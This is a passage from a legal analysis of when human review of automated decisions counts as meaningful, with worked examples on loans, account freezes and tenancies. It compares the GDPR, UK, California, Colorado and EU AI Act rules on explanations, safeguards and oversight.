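The ICO does not count ad hoc spot-checking as meaningful involvement because some decisions will go unchecked. If a lender's officers examine one automated refusal in ten before it goes out, the other nine applicants are still subject to solely automated decisions. If an officer opens 20 files in a batch of 300, finds nothing wrong and releases all 300 with one click, the decisions in the 280 files she didn't open are also solely automated, even though she approved them.

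Careful design cannot make up for cases that no person looks at. In the ICO's view, building a system is not meaningful involvement in its decisions, because that work happens long before anyone's case exists.

Sampling is a proper way to check the reviewers. The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of past decisions, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. This audit is in addition to a review of every case.

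### A worked example with 600 flagged accounts

Suppose a bank's software flags 600 accounts a day to be frozen for suspected fraud, and one of three reviewers must confirm each freeze before it takes effect. If each reviewer works 7.5 hours a day, they have an average of 135 seconds per case.

That figure leaves out breaks and telephone calls. If 60 of the customers need a ten-minute call, the calls take 10 hours and leave 75 seconds to read each of the 600 files. The bank might also follow the EDPS's advice that more than one person should independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. If the same three employees read every file twice and made no calls, they would have 67.5 seconds for each reading, so adding this safeguard without hiring more staff can weaken the review.

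The reviewers overturn 1% of the flags, or six a day. The rate could be this low because the software is accurate, as the bank could argue, or because the reviewers are rubber-stamping the flags, as a customer's lawyer could argue.

If the software flags 600 accounts a day and is wrong about 1% of them, it makes six mistakes a day. Perfect reviewers overturn only those six flags, or 1% of the total, and no customer loses access to her money by mistake.

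If the software is wrong about 5% of those accounts, it makes 30 mistakes a day. Reviewers who catch only a fifth of these mistakes also overturn six flags a day, or 1% of the total. The bank then wrongly freezes the other 24 accounts, which affects 6,000 customers over 250 working days.

More generally, let *e* be the share of flags that are wrong and *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch. If the reviewers never overturn a correct flag, then

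overturn rate = *e* × *c*.

Any two values whose product is 0.01 fit the bank's figures, including an error rate of 2% with half the errors caught and an error rate of 10% with a tenth of them caught. If reviewers also overturn a share *f* of the correct flags, the formula becomes

overturn rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Reviewers who ignored the files and overturned one flag in a hundred at random would have a *c* and an *f* of 1% each. Their overturn rate would be 1% however bad the software was. If the software made 30 mistakes a day, they would catch one by chance every three or four days.

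An average can also hide differences between reviewers. If one reviewer overturns 3% of her cases and two others overturn none, the average is 1%. If the bank assigns accounts at random, those two are probably approving whatever they receive, which would leave 400 customers a day without a real reviewer. The EDPS recommends documenting how often reviewers agree with one another, which would reveal this problem.

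A high overturn rate does not prove that a process is sound. The EDPS considers a system deficient if it needs frequent correction, and thinks it should not be used until the organisation has dealt with the risks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation, and it kept the measure in its final guidance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

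### Planted test cases

To tell the two explanations apart, the bank has to give its reviewers cases that it knows contain errors and count how many they catch. The Dutch authority describes one such test, "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading data or wrong outputs and sees whether they object. The EDPS proposes a similar test that would record how accurately and how quickly reviewers respond.

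Suppose the bank invents 50 harmless accounts, attaches a fraud flag to each and mixes them into the queue over ten working days. The five extra files a day would reduce the time for each real case by about one second. The share of planted flags that reviewers reject is an estimate of the share of errors they catch. The bank can then estimate the software's error rate by dividing the overturn rate by that share. If reviewers reject ten of the 50 planted flags and the overturn rate is 1%, the estimate is 0.01 ÷ 0.2, or 5%.

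The estimate is rough, because 10 out of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 11% to 33%, at 95% confidence, and so with a software error rate of about 3% to 9%. But it clearly rules out that the reviewers are perfect and the software is wrong only 1% of the time.

The result also depends on how the bank designs the test. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the reviewers will look better than they are. If every planted flag is wrong, a reviewer can do well by simply rejecting more flags, so the bank should include some flags it knows to be correct and count how many of those she overturns. Reviewers may also read more carefully while they know they are being tested. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, and that this depends partly on how the organisation explains the monitoring to them.

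The bank could instead have a specialist re-examine a random tenth of each day's cases, as in the audits the EDPS suggests. If the software is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewers are perfect, the specialist will find no mistaken freezes among the 60 files. In the other scenario, she will find two or three a day. This method has the advantage of using real errors, but it works only if she has more time or better information than the first reviewer had. At 15 minutes a file, the sample would take 15 hours, a full day's work for two more people.

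Even a reliable catch rate of 20% would not settle whether Article 22 applies to the freezes. The four definitions concern what a reviewer is able to do and whether she assesses the case, and none sets a minimum share of errors she has to catch. A reviewer who studies each file conscientiously but misses four errors in five may well satisfy them, while one who approves every output without reading the files does not, even if the system is nearly perfect. A low catch rate does give the bank a reason to look for the cause. If the cause is the 135 seconds, the Dutch authority's warning about time pressure applies, and the bank may have been making solely automated decisions even though it employs three reviewers.

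## When a solely automated decision is allowed and what the person is owed

Article 22(2) of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision with a significant effect if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. A pending EU proposal would change these rules. According to a report by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal, 2026), experts objected that the change goes beyond the technical adjustments such a bill is meant to make.

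### Contract, law and consent

The contract exception covers decisions that are necessary to enter into or perform a contract. In their joint guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities interpret "necessary" strictly, so a controller can't rely on this exception if another effective method would intrude less on the person. Their example of a case that could qualify is a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and can't practically find suitable candidates without first using software to remove irrelevant applications. An employer with 40 applicants could not make the same argument, because one person can read that many applications in about a day.

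The lender in the earlier example, whose software refused 300 of 1,000 applicants, is closer to the second employer. At five minutes a file, reading the 300 would take 25 hours, or about a day's work for three employees. The lender's officers already read the other 700 files, so it would be hard to show that they cannot read these too. The lender could argue that it sells instant loans and its customers want speed, which is a reasonable argument for automating approvals but a weaker one for refusals, since an applicant whom the software would refuse loses little by waiting a day for an officer to read the file.

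If a controller relies on a law, that law must authorise the decision and contain suitable safeguards. The Dutch act that supplements the GDPR, for instance, lets organisations automate decisions they need to make to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, provided the decisions are not based on profiling. A benefits office can therefore stop child benefit automatically when a child turns 18, because it needs only a date of birth to do so. It could not use this provision to automatically refuse a benefit to someone whom a model rates as a likely fraudster.

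Selecting people for closer checks is a harder case. The Dutch government asked whether the tax administration needed additional legislation for software that selects tax returns and benefit applications. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens answered in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that a specific law is needed if only the computer decides on the consequences. State secretaries Van Marum and Struycken (2025) told parliament that selection needs no such law if its effects follow only after human review. If officials rubber-stamp the selections, the administration does need one.

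Explicit consent requires an express statement from someone who knows what she is agreeing to and is free to refuse. A lender could meet this test by offering each applicant a choice between an immediate decision by software and a decision by an officer within two days, on the same terms. An employer that accepts applications only from people who tick a box agreeing to automated selection would probably fail it, because a job-seeker who refuses loses any chance of the job. The European Commission rejected a consent exception in 1992 because of this inequality.

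Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and trade union membership. A controller may base an automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case it must have suitable safeguards in place. For example, if an insurer's software refuses life cover because of a diagnosis, the insurer needs the applicant's explicit consent to use her diagnosis, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, even if automation is necessary for the contract. The same applies to a lender whose software reads bank statements and counts union dues against the applicant.

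### The four safeguards

Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least provide human intervention on request and let the person express her point of view and contest the decision. If the controller relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. As a further safeguard, Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to tell people about any automated decision-making, the logic involved and the consequences to expect.

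Without notice the other safeguards are of little use, because people who don't know that software made a decision don't ask for a review of it. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) describes a Dutch tenant named Jason who waited a long time for social housing and was never invited to a viewing. He requested his data and discovered that the software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first selection. Debt collection may have a similar problem. In October 2026, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported on a sample of 29 Dutch agencies, some of which use algorithms to estimate whether a debtor will pay. According to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), some of the agencies' decisions appeared to be fully automated. Welingelichte Kringen's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* adds that agencies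 may be making such decisions without realising it. Agencies that don't realise this are unlikely to tell debtors about the decisions.

A reviewer who provides human intervention on request needs the same authority, competence and information as one who reviews a decision before it takes effect. Article 22(3) does not specify whether the original decision is suspended during the review, so a refusal normally stands until the reviewer changes it.

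The right to express a view lets the person add facts the software lacked, such as who owes a debt listed on a loan applicant's record.

To contest a decision, the person also needs to know the grounds for it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes online job assessments in which the employer sees more detailed results than the candidate. In its view, it is difficult, if not impossible, for candidates to defend themselves against results they have not seen.

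### What review afterwards can achieve

Review after a decision reaches only the people who ask for it, and often comes too late to help them. By the time a loan officer reverses a refusal, someone else may have bought the house. The reviewer also starts from a decision her employer has already made, which may anchor her judgment more strongly than a score would.

Review afterwards does have one real advantage, which is that the applicant takes part. Suppose 30 of the lender's 300 automated refusals are wrong. Hurried officers who check all 300 beforehand and catch a fifth of the errors correct six. An officer who reviews refusals afterwards, with the applicant's explanation in front of her, might catch four errors in five. But if only three of the 30 people ask, she corrects two or three refusals. In general, if *r* is the share of wrongly refused people who ask and *d* the share of their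 cases that the reviewer puts right, then

share of errors corrected = *r* × *d*.

If *d* is 80%, reviews after the decision would correct as many errors as the hurried check only if a quarter of the wrongly refused applicants asked for one. Even then, the corrections would come later and go to the more persistent applicants.

These reviews can also help people who never complained. If ten applicants prove that the software counted a former spouse's debt as theirs, the lender has reason to check its other refusals for the same error. Article 22(3) does not expressly require that check, but the GDPR's general duty to keep personal data accurate supports doing so.

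### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Lawyers long disagreed about whether people can demand an explanation of an automated decision. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions an explanation, but Article 22(3) does not, and recitals are not binding on their own. Metikoš (2023) cites an article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi whose title says the GDPR contains no right to an explanation.

The question reached the EU's highest court after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers. An automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic involved. The bureau went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected it from saying more than it already had, and lost in October 2019. The court noted that the bureau had told CK little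 more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

CK received nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had done enough. She challenged this before Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. He thought the bureau should disclose the data it had used about her, its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the bureau's answer. She had good reason to check it, because the score the bureau had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her based on the bureau's assessment.

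In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h), the right of access to information about automated decisions. It reasoned that a person who does not understand the grounds for a decision cannot properly express a view on it or contest it. The controller must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. These duties apply even if the system is complex.

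The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For profiling like CK's, it suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. The loan applicant might learn, for example, that she would have received the loan if the unpaid debt had not been counted, and she could then reply that the debt isn't hers. The bureau also had to explain why its actual assessment of CK differed from the score it had sent her.

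A statement of this kind can be true and still hide the main problem, because several changes to someone's data may each reverse a refusal, and the controller chooses which to mention. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man who was refused a loan by software. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. If the lender had told him only that a higher income would have helped, he would have had no reason to suspect discrimination.

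The Court held that if a controller believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a competent court. That body weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but should not refuse all information. An Austrian provision excluded access as a rule if it would endanger a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit this, because a member state cannot fix the result of the balancing in advance.

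In the loan case, a judge might read the scoring formula privately, let the applicant learn that the debt caused the refusal, and keep the exact weights secret. This protects the bureau's method while giving her something to contest. But she has to trust the judge or the authority to notice if the explanation is false, and she may need to bring a case over a small loan to get the explanation.

### The Dutch draft on explanations

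In April 2026, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published 31 pages of draft guidance on how organisations should provide these explanations and accepted comments until 26 May. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a workshop the authority held that month, announced the guidance for later in the year. The authority does not appear to have issued a final version by early October.

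The draft distinguishes between general and specific explanations. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), an organisation must give everyone a general explanation without being asked, usually before the decision. It covers the categories of data the organisation may use and how much weight the factors carry overall. A lender could put this explanation next to the application form. The organisation gives a specific explanation of one person's decision on request. It includes the data the algorithm used about that person, the weight of each factor in their case, intermediate results such as scores, and how all this led to the outcome. The organisation normally has a month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex, so a home buyer may well lose the house before receiving the explanation.

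The authority wants organisations to write plainly and put the main points first, with further detail a click away. It gives the example of a lender telling an applicant that she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1", which means nothing to her. A better explanation would say that the lender rejected her application and that the amount she asked for affected the result most.

How much an organisation can explain depends on its model. One of the authority's examples is a model that predicts house prices in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 for each square metre. Anyone can work out that an 80-square-metre house comes to €500,000 and that another ten square metres would add €50,000. For more complex models, techniques such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* points out that these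 techniques leave the model's internal structure opaque. The authority cites a study which found that no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it, so organisations may have to add further information. In this respect the draft seems more demanding than the Court, which thought that telling the person what would have changed the result might be enough.

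The authority knows of no technique that sufficiently explains an automated decision made by an opaque model. Before deploying such a model, an organisation must therefore establish whether it will be able to explain the results. Asking a large language model for its reasons does not solve the problem. In the authority's example, a model answers that the square root of 9 is 3 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. The explanation correctly justifies the answer but does not show how the model arrived at it. A language model that refuses a loan could likewise give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

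Lawyers writing on Mondaq conclude that the draft may make it practically impossible to use an opaque language model lawfully for solely automated decisions. They call this one of the strictest positions so far and argue that the laws do not generally require perfect explainability. In their view, a business can still describe the data, the policies it applied, the model version and how it tested the system. Those details would provide much of a general explanation, but they would not explain why the model refused a particular applicant, which the Court's judgment entitles her to know.

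The draft treats trade secrets much as the Court does. An organisation may limit an explanation to protect a specific secret, or to stop people from manipulating the system, but it must show a concrete risk. It must also tell the person that it has left something out, why it did so, and that she can complain to the authority or go to court.

### How many people know of the right

Safeguards that depend on a request protect only people who know they can make one. The research firm Invior surveyed people's awareness of their rights for Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens in April 2025, and the authority published the results on 21 April 2026. PPC Land reports that Invior invited 10,000 members of its online citizens' panel and that 1,480 completed the questionnaire. Of these, 37% did not know that they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a consequential decision about them.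 Far more knew of their other rights, such as the right to ask what an organisation does with their data (89%) and the right to have it corrected or deleted (81%).

The true level of awareness may be lower. Invior weighted the answers by age and gender, but people who join an online panel and finish a survey about algorithms may still be better informed than most. Some respondents may also have guessed. The list of rights included an invented one, "the right not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed it was real. If respondents who did not know of the right to human intervention said it was real at the same rate, only about 41% of all respondents really knew of it, instead of 63%. However, the invented right is a poor control because it sounds much like Article 22.

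Invior also asked whether an organisation had ever made an adverse decision about the respondent without being able to explain it, and 19% said yes. Of this group, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the authority, and 39% complained to no one. Among those who did not report the decision, 31% did not know they could, and 27% did not know where or how. The 44% who complained to the organisation is well above the quarter needed in the loan example for review afterwards to match a hurried check beforehand. But the question did not cover whether software had made the decision, and a complaint is not necessarily a request for human review. The question also missed people who did not know there was a decision to complain about, as Jason did not before he asked for his data.

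## Laws that permit automated decisions and attach safeguards

Article 22 requires a controller to qualify for an exception before it automates a significant decision. The United Kingdom reversed this default in 2025. An organisation there may generally automate such decisions if it tells the people affected and lets them request human review. California, Colorado and Connecticut (in its Public Act 26-15) have also adopted rules that allow automated decisions by default. The California and Colorado rules cover loans, jobs and housing.

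### What the United Kingdom changed

The UK's Article 22 used to be almost identical to the EU's, as the old wording in Fieldfisher's *Article 22* shows. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles do not apply retroactively, so the old Article 22 still governs a refusal made in January 2026.

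Article 22A keeps much the same basic test for which decisions the rules cover. But anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must now consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. If a loan officer signs a refusal that closely follows an automated score, this counts against finding that the involvement was meaningful. The change moves the law slightly towards the European Parliament's failed proposal to cover "predominantly" automated decisions, although a decision that relies heavily on profiling can still fall outside the rules if the officer really assessed the case.

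In the EU, the lender whose software refused 300 of 1,000 applicants would struggle to show that automation was necessary for a contract, but in the UK it no longer has to show this. Like any controller, it needs a lawful basis for using personal data, but it can rely on its legitimate interests, meaning a purpose that the applicants' own interests do not outweigh. An employer with 40 applicants can make the same argument. Both must still use accurate data, treat people fairly and comply with discrimination law.

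Article 22B keeps a ban on automated decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data, so a single item of health data among fifty other items brings the whole decision under the ban. There are two exceptions. The first applies if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. On this wording, an insurer could not rely on an applicant's consent to the use of her diagnosis if it also used credit data to which she had not consented. The second applies if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

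The article also forbids solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new lawful basis that the same act created for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. An organisation using this basis does not have to weigh its purpose against the interests of the people concerned.

### The UK safeguards and the minister's powers

Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires four safeguards for every solely automated decision with a significant effect. The controller must give the person information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These duties apply whatever the controller's lawful basis, whereas Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR lists safeguards only for decisions based on contract or consent.

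The duty to inform could improve on the EU rule because it concerns decisions "taken in relation to" the person, so a general paragraph in a privacy notice might not satisfy it. If lenders had to state in each refusal letter that software had made the decision, fewer people would have to request their data to find out, as the Dutch tenant did. But Article 22C sets no deadline, does not specify how much the controller must explain, and does not suspend the decision during a review.

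The Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may take them into account but are not bound by them. It is therefore uncertain whether a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22A, and how detailed an explanation an applicant can demand.

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful and when it does not. For example, regulations could provide that checking one file in ten is enough, contrary to the ICO's current view, or that an approval given within ten seconds never counts as meaningful. The minister can also determine which kinds of decision have a "similarly significant" effect. The power over safeguards is narrower. Regulations can add measures, specify how and when controllers must provide them, or rule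 out inadequate ones, but they cannot amend Article 22C. Both Houses of Parliament must approve any such regulations but normally cannot change the text.

The act sets different rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police rules cover only decisions with adverse effects. A police force can withhold the four safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review is required even when a suspect cannot be told about the decision and so cannot ask for one.

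For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The rule therefore apparently does not cover a decision if an officer had this opportunity but never used it. For banks and benefits offices, by contrast, a decision that a human merely rubber-stamps is still solely automated.

### The case for and against the UK reform

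The government considered the old exceptions narrow and hard to apply, and believed they discouraged organisations from using automation that would benefit the public. In its view, people mainly need to know about a decision and be able to challenge it, and the law can guarantee both without a ban.

The reform might also help loan applicants. The easiest way for a lender to avoid a ban is to have an employee approve each refusal. An employee with two minutes per file may catch few errors, but if the lender persuades the regulator that this involvement is meaningful, the applicant loses the right to human intervention under Article 22. An applicant might be better off with an openly automated refusal and a reviewer who has time to hear her side, provided she asks for the review.

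Critics told Parliament that the bill would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data were involved. They also saw it as a missed opportunity to improve the safeguards, and objected that it would let ministers redefine the central concepts.

The first objection describes the reform accurately, and the harm depends largely on how many people use the safeguards. If only three of the 30 wrongly refused applicants in the earlier example ask for review, at least 27 remain wrongly refused. Under the old law, some of them would have had grounds for complaint simply because the lender had no valid exception. Now they must show that the lender failed to provide a safeguard or broke another rule, for example by using inaccurate data.

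The objection to ministerial powers seems serious even though regulations cannot amend the safeguards in Article 22C, because those safeguards apply only if a decision lacks meaningful human involvement. If a minister declared that a token check was meaningful, every decision with such a check would fall outside Articles 22B and 22C without any change to their wording. People subject to those decisions would lose the right to human intervention, and the ban on using sensitive data would no longer apply. A minister could also use the power to protect people, by declaring that token checks do not count as meaningful in whole industries.

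### The EU's proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have rewritten Article 22 of the GDPR.

The present text gives a person "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, with three exceptions. The Commission's version dropped the word "right" and allowed a controller to take such a decision only if one of the same three conditions applied. By itself this would have changed little, because *SCHUFA* already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions, although a court might then have read the article less generously.

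The more important change was to the contract exception. Under the Commission's wording, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. This would have overturned the data protection authorities' strict reading of the exception. The lender would no longer have been denied the exception merely because its officers had time to read 300 more files. EU law would have moved close to the UK's for loans, jobs and tenancies, which involve a prospective contract. A benefits office would have gained much less, since it usually has no contract with claimants.

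The Council, where member state governments negotiate EU laws, soon considered a different text. Its presidency, which chairs the negotiations, circulated the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 20 February for a meeting a week later. According to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties organisations, the changes to the "architecture" of Article 22 appeared to have been dropped, along with a new definition of personal data that EDRi had also opposed. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* attributes the retreat to objections from civil society, academics, data protection authorities and others.

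Supporters of a broader reform were disappointed with the Council's approach. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (June 2026) criticised the Council for a text that "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and leaves more to the regulators, whose strict interpretations had, in its view, made reform necessary. Article 22, for example, says only "necessary", and the strict test comes from the authorities' guidelines. Leaving the text unchanged therefore preserves that test, which EDRi sees as protection for applicants and supporters of the reform see as the problem.

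The presidency's compromise is a negotiating draft and does not bind the European Parliament, which could still support the Commission's wording. The Council and Parliament must agree on the same text before anything changes. The EU dealt with the AI Act amendments separately because it had to postpone August deadlines (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026), and those amendments became law in July 2026. The Council and Parliament do not appear to have agreed on the GDPR amendments by early October, so Article 22 still applies in its original form.

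### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. Those rules do not apply if a reviewer who meets the regulations' definition of human involvement takes part in each decision.

The regulations cover decisions that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment, independent contracting work, compensation or healthcare, according to PYMNTS, a news site on payments. They do not cover government bodies or many non-profit organisations, because the underlying act applies only to businesses, and they usually exclude small firms too. If software denies a Californian a public benefit, that person therefore has to rely on other laws.

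During drafting, the CPPA deleted all references to artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that a company could avoid the rules by describing its algorithm as AI. The agency rejected this concern because the definition covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making, whatever the company calls it.

A business must notify people before it uses the technology and, on request, tell them how it used the technology in their case. It must also let them opt out, so an applicant can prevent an automated refusal. The EU and UK safeguards generally let her ask for human intervention only after the decision.

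However, businesses often don't have to offer the opt-out. CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized* lists three exceptions. One applies if the business lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The regulations, as quoted by Lowenstein Sandler, set much the same requirements for this reviewer as they do in defining human involvement.

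A business that wants to save labour will usually prefer to offer an appeal rather than an opt-out. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for flats and its software refuses 300. If 5% of all applicants opt out at the start, employees must decide 50 applications. If the company offers an appeal instead and a tenth of the refused applicants use it, employees must review 30. The company can also run every application through its software, without a separate process for opt-outs. But applicants who appeal must persuade a reviewer to reverse a decision the company has already made, while those who opt out get a first decision from a person.

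The other exceptions cover admission and hiring, and the allocation of work and pay. The hiring exception is meant for software that assesses how well an applicant would do the job. The regulations' definition of "performance at work" excludes, among other things, union membership and where people go when they are off duty, so an employer that screens applicants for union sympathies cannot use the exception. Under these rules, an employer that uses the software properly owes a rejected applicant only notice and information about how the software was used, not an opt-out or an appeal. This is surprising because the GDPR's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention as one of its two examples of a significant automated decision.

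### Colorado's broader coverage and weaker right

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 and replaced it before most of it had been put into practice. The new law drops the old one's duties of care and risk assessments and relies mainly on notices (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 on education, employment, residential leases and purchases, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services.

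Colorado's act, unlike the other laws, does not require a decision to be solely automated. It applies if software "materially influences" the decision, which means that the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The decisions of the loan officers who read 700 files and considered each applicant's score would fall outside Article 22 and the UK and California rules if the officers' involvement was meaningful. Colorado's act would still cover the lender if the scores affected those decisions. Lenders therefore have much less reason to employ a nominal reviewer, since doing so would not free them from their duties under the act.

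The act has many exclusions. It does not cover advertising, routine scheduling, tools that only summarise information for a person, or activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, including identity verification. A company whose software wrongly rejects an applicant as a suspected impostor may therefore have no duties to that person under the act. Insurers subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and most of the act applies to many healthcare organisations only when they act as employers.

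A deployer must give notice before using the system, but a prominent link or sign is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer must send a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it within 30 days. It must also explain how to get further details, such as the system's name and the data sources. An adverse outcome can be a refusal or an offer on worse terms. For example, a landlord who asks for a deposit so high that the applicant cannot take the flat must send the same explanation.

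On request, the deployer must tell the person how to correct inaccurate data and give her an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". This last requirement directly forbids rubber-stamping, but proving a breach would require evidence of how the reviewer worked, such as the test cases described earlier.

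The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. A lender might argue that a five-minute review is unreasonable for a $100 loan, but could hardly argue the same for a mortgage. It is less clear whether a company may refuse reviews because too many people ask for them. If it may, the right would be weakest where a system makes the most mistakes. The state's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 to clarify the right.

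The qualification does not apply to correcting data, but a correction may not change the decision. The act does not require a deployer to correct opinions, predictions or scores. Someone could have a false debt removed from her record and still face the refusal based on it, unless the deployer also reconsiders the decision.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and it gives individuals no new right to sue. Before taking action, the attorney general must give the organisation 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little capacity, the department will probably investigate patterns of complaints rather than most individual refusals. People can still sue under existing laws, such as those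 against discrimination, and compliance with the act is no defence to those claims.

### One refusal under four sets of rules

Suppose that in 2027 a woman applies online for a flat from a company that lets several thousand homes. The company's software finds an eviction under her name in a court register and rejects her application within seconds. The eviction was of someone else with the same name, but no employee looks at the file. For the table, assume that the company uses no sensitive data and is large enough for California's rules to apply, and that the EU has not changed Article 22 by then.

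| | GDPR | United Kingdom | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May software decide without a person? | Only under an exception | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, if the company offers an opt-out or an appeal | Yes, with notice and the rights below |
| What must the company tell her without being asked? | That it automates such decisions, the logic involved and the likely consequences | Information about the decision, with no fixed deadline | That it uses the technology, before it does so | That it uses the technology; within 30 days of the refusal, what part the software played |
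| Can she avoid the software beforehand? | Yes, if the company relies on her consent and she withholds it | No general right | Yes, unless the company offers an appeal | No |
| Can she have a person review the refusal? | Yes, if the company relies on contract or consent | Yes | Yes, if the company offers an appeal instead of the opt-out | Yes, to the extent commercially reasonable |
| What if an employee had properly assessed the file and the software's result? | Article 22 would not apply | Articles 22B and 22C would not apply | The rules on automated decisions would not apply | The act would still apply if the result materially influenced the refusal |

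In the EU, the company would probably struggle to qualify for an exception. It could rely on contract only if it could not reasonably have employees read the applications, and on consent only if applicants could choose a human decision without losing their chance of the flat. If neither exception holds, the refusal was unlawful from the start, and the woman can complain without first asking for a review. In the UK, the same refusal can be lawful even though the company had enough employees to read every application. Her best argument there is that the company used inaccurate data about her.

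If the landlord bought a recommendation from a tenant-screening firm, EU law may also give the applicant a claim against that firm. On the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the firm itself made the decision if the landlord drew strongly on its recommendation, and it would have to explain that recommendation to her. Colorado's act requires the firm to tell the landlord about its system, including known limitations, but she has to get her explanation through the landlord.

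None of the four sets of rules expressly requires the company to hold the flat while a reviewer reconsiders the refusal. In Colorado, the company has up to 30 days after the refusal to explain it, and another tenant may have moved in by then. A correction would still help her with the company's next vacancy. She would need the EU's ban or California's opt-out to have a person consider her before this flat is gone, and in California the company can offer an appeal instead of the opt-out.

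## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act binds the company that builds the software as well as the organisation that uses it to make a decision, whereas the laws described so far mainly bind the organisation. The Act requires human oversight of every high-risk AI system, so assigned people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop the system. These duties will apply to recruitment, lending and similar uses from December 2027, sixteen months later than the EU first planned.

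### Which systems are high-risk

A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing or border control. A system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or as such a product itself.

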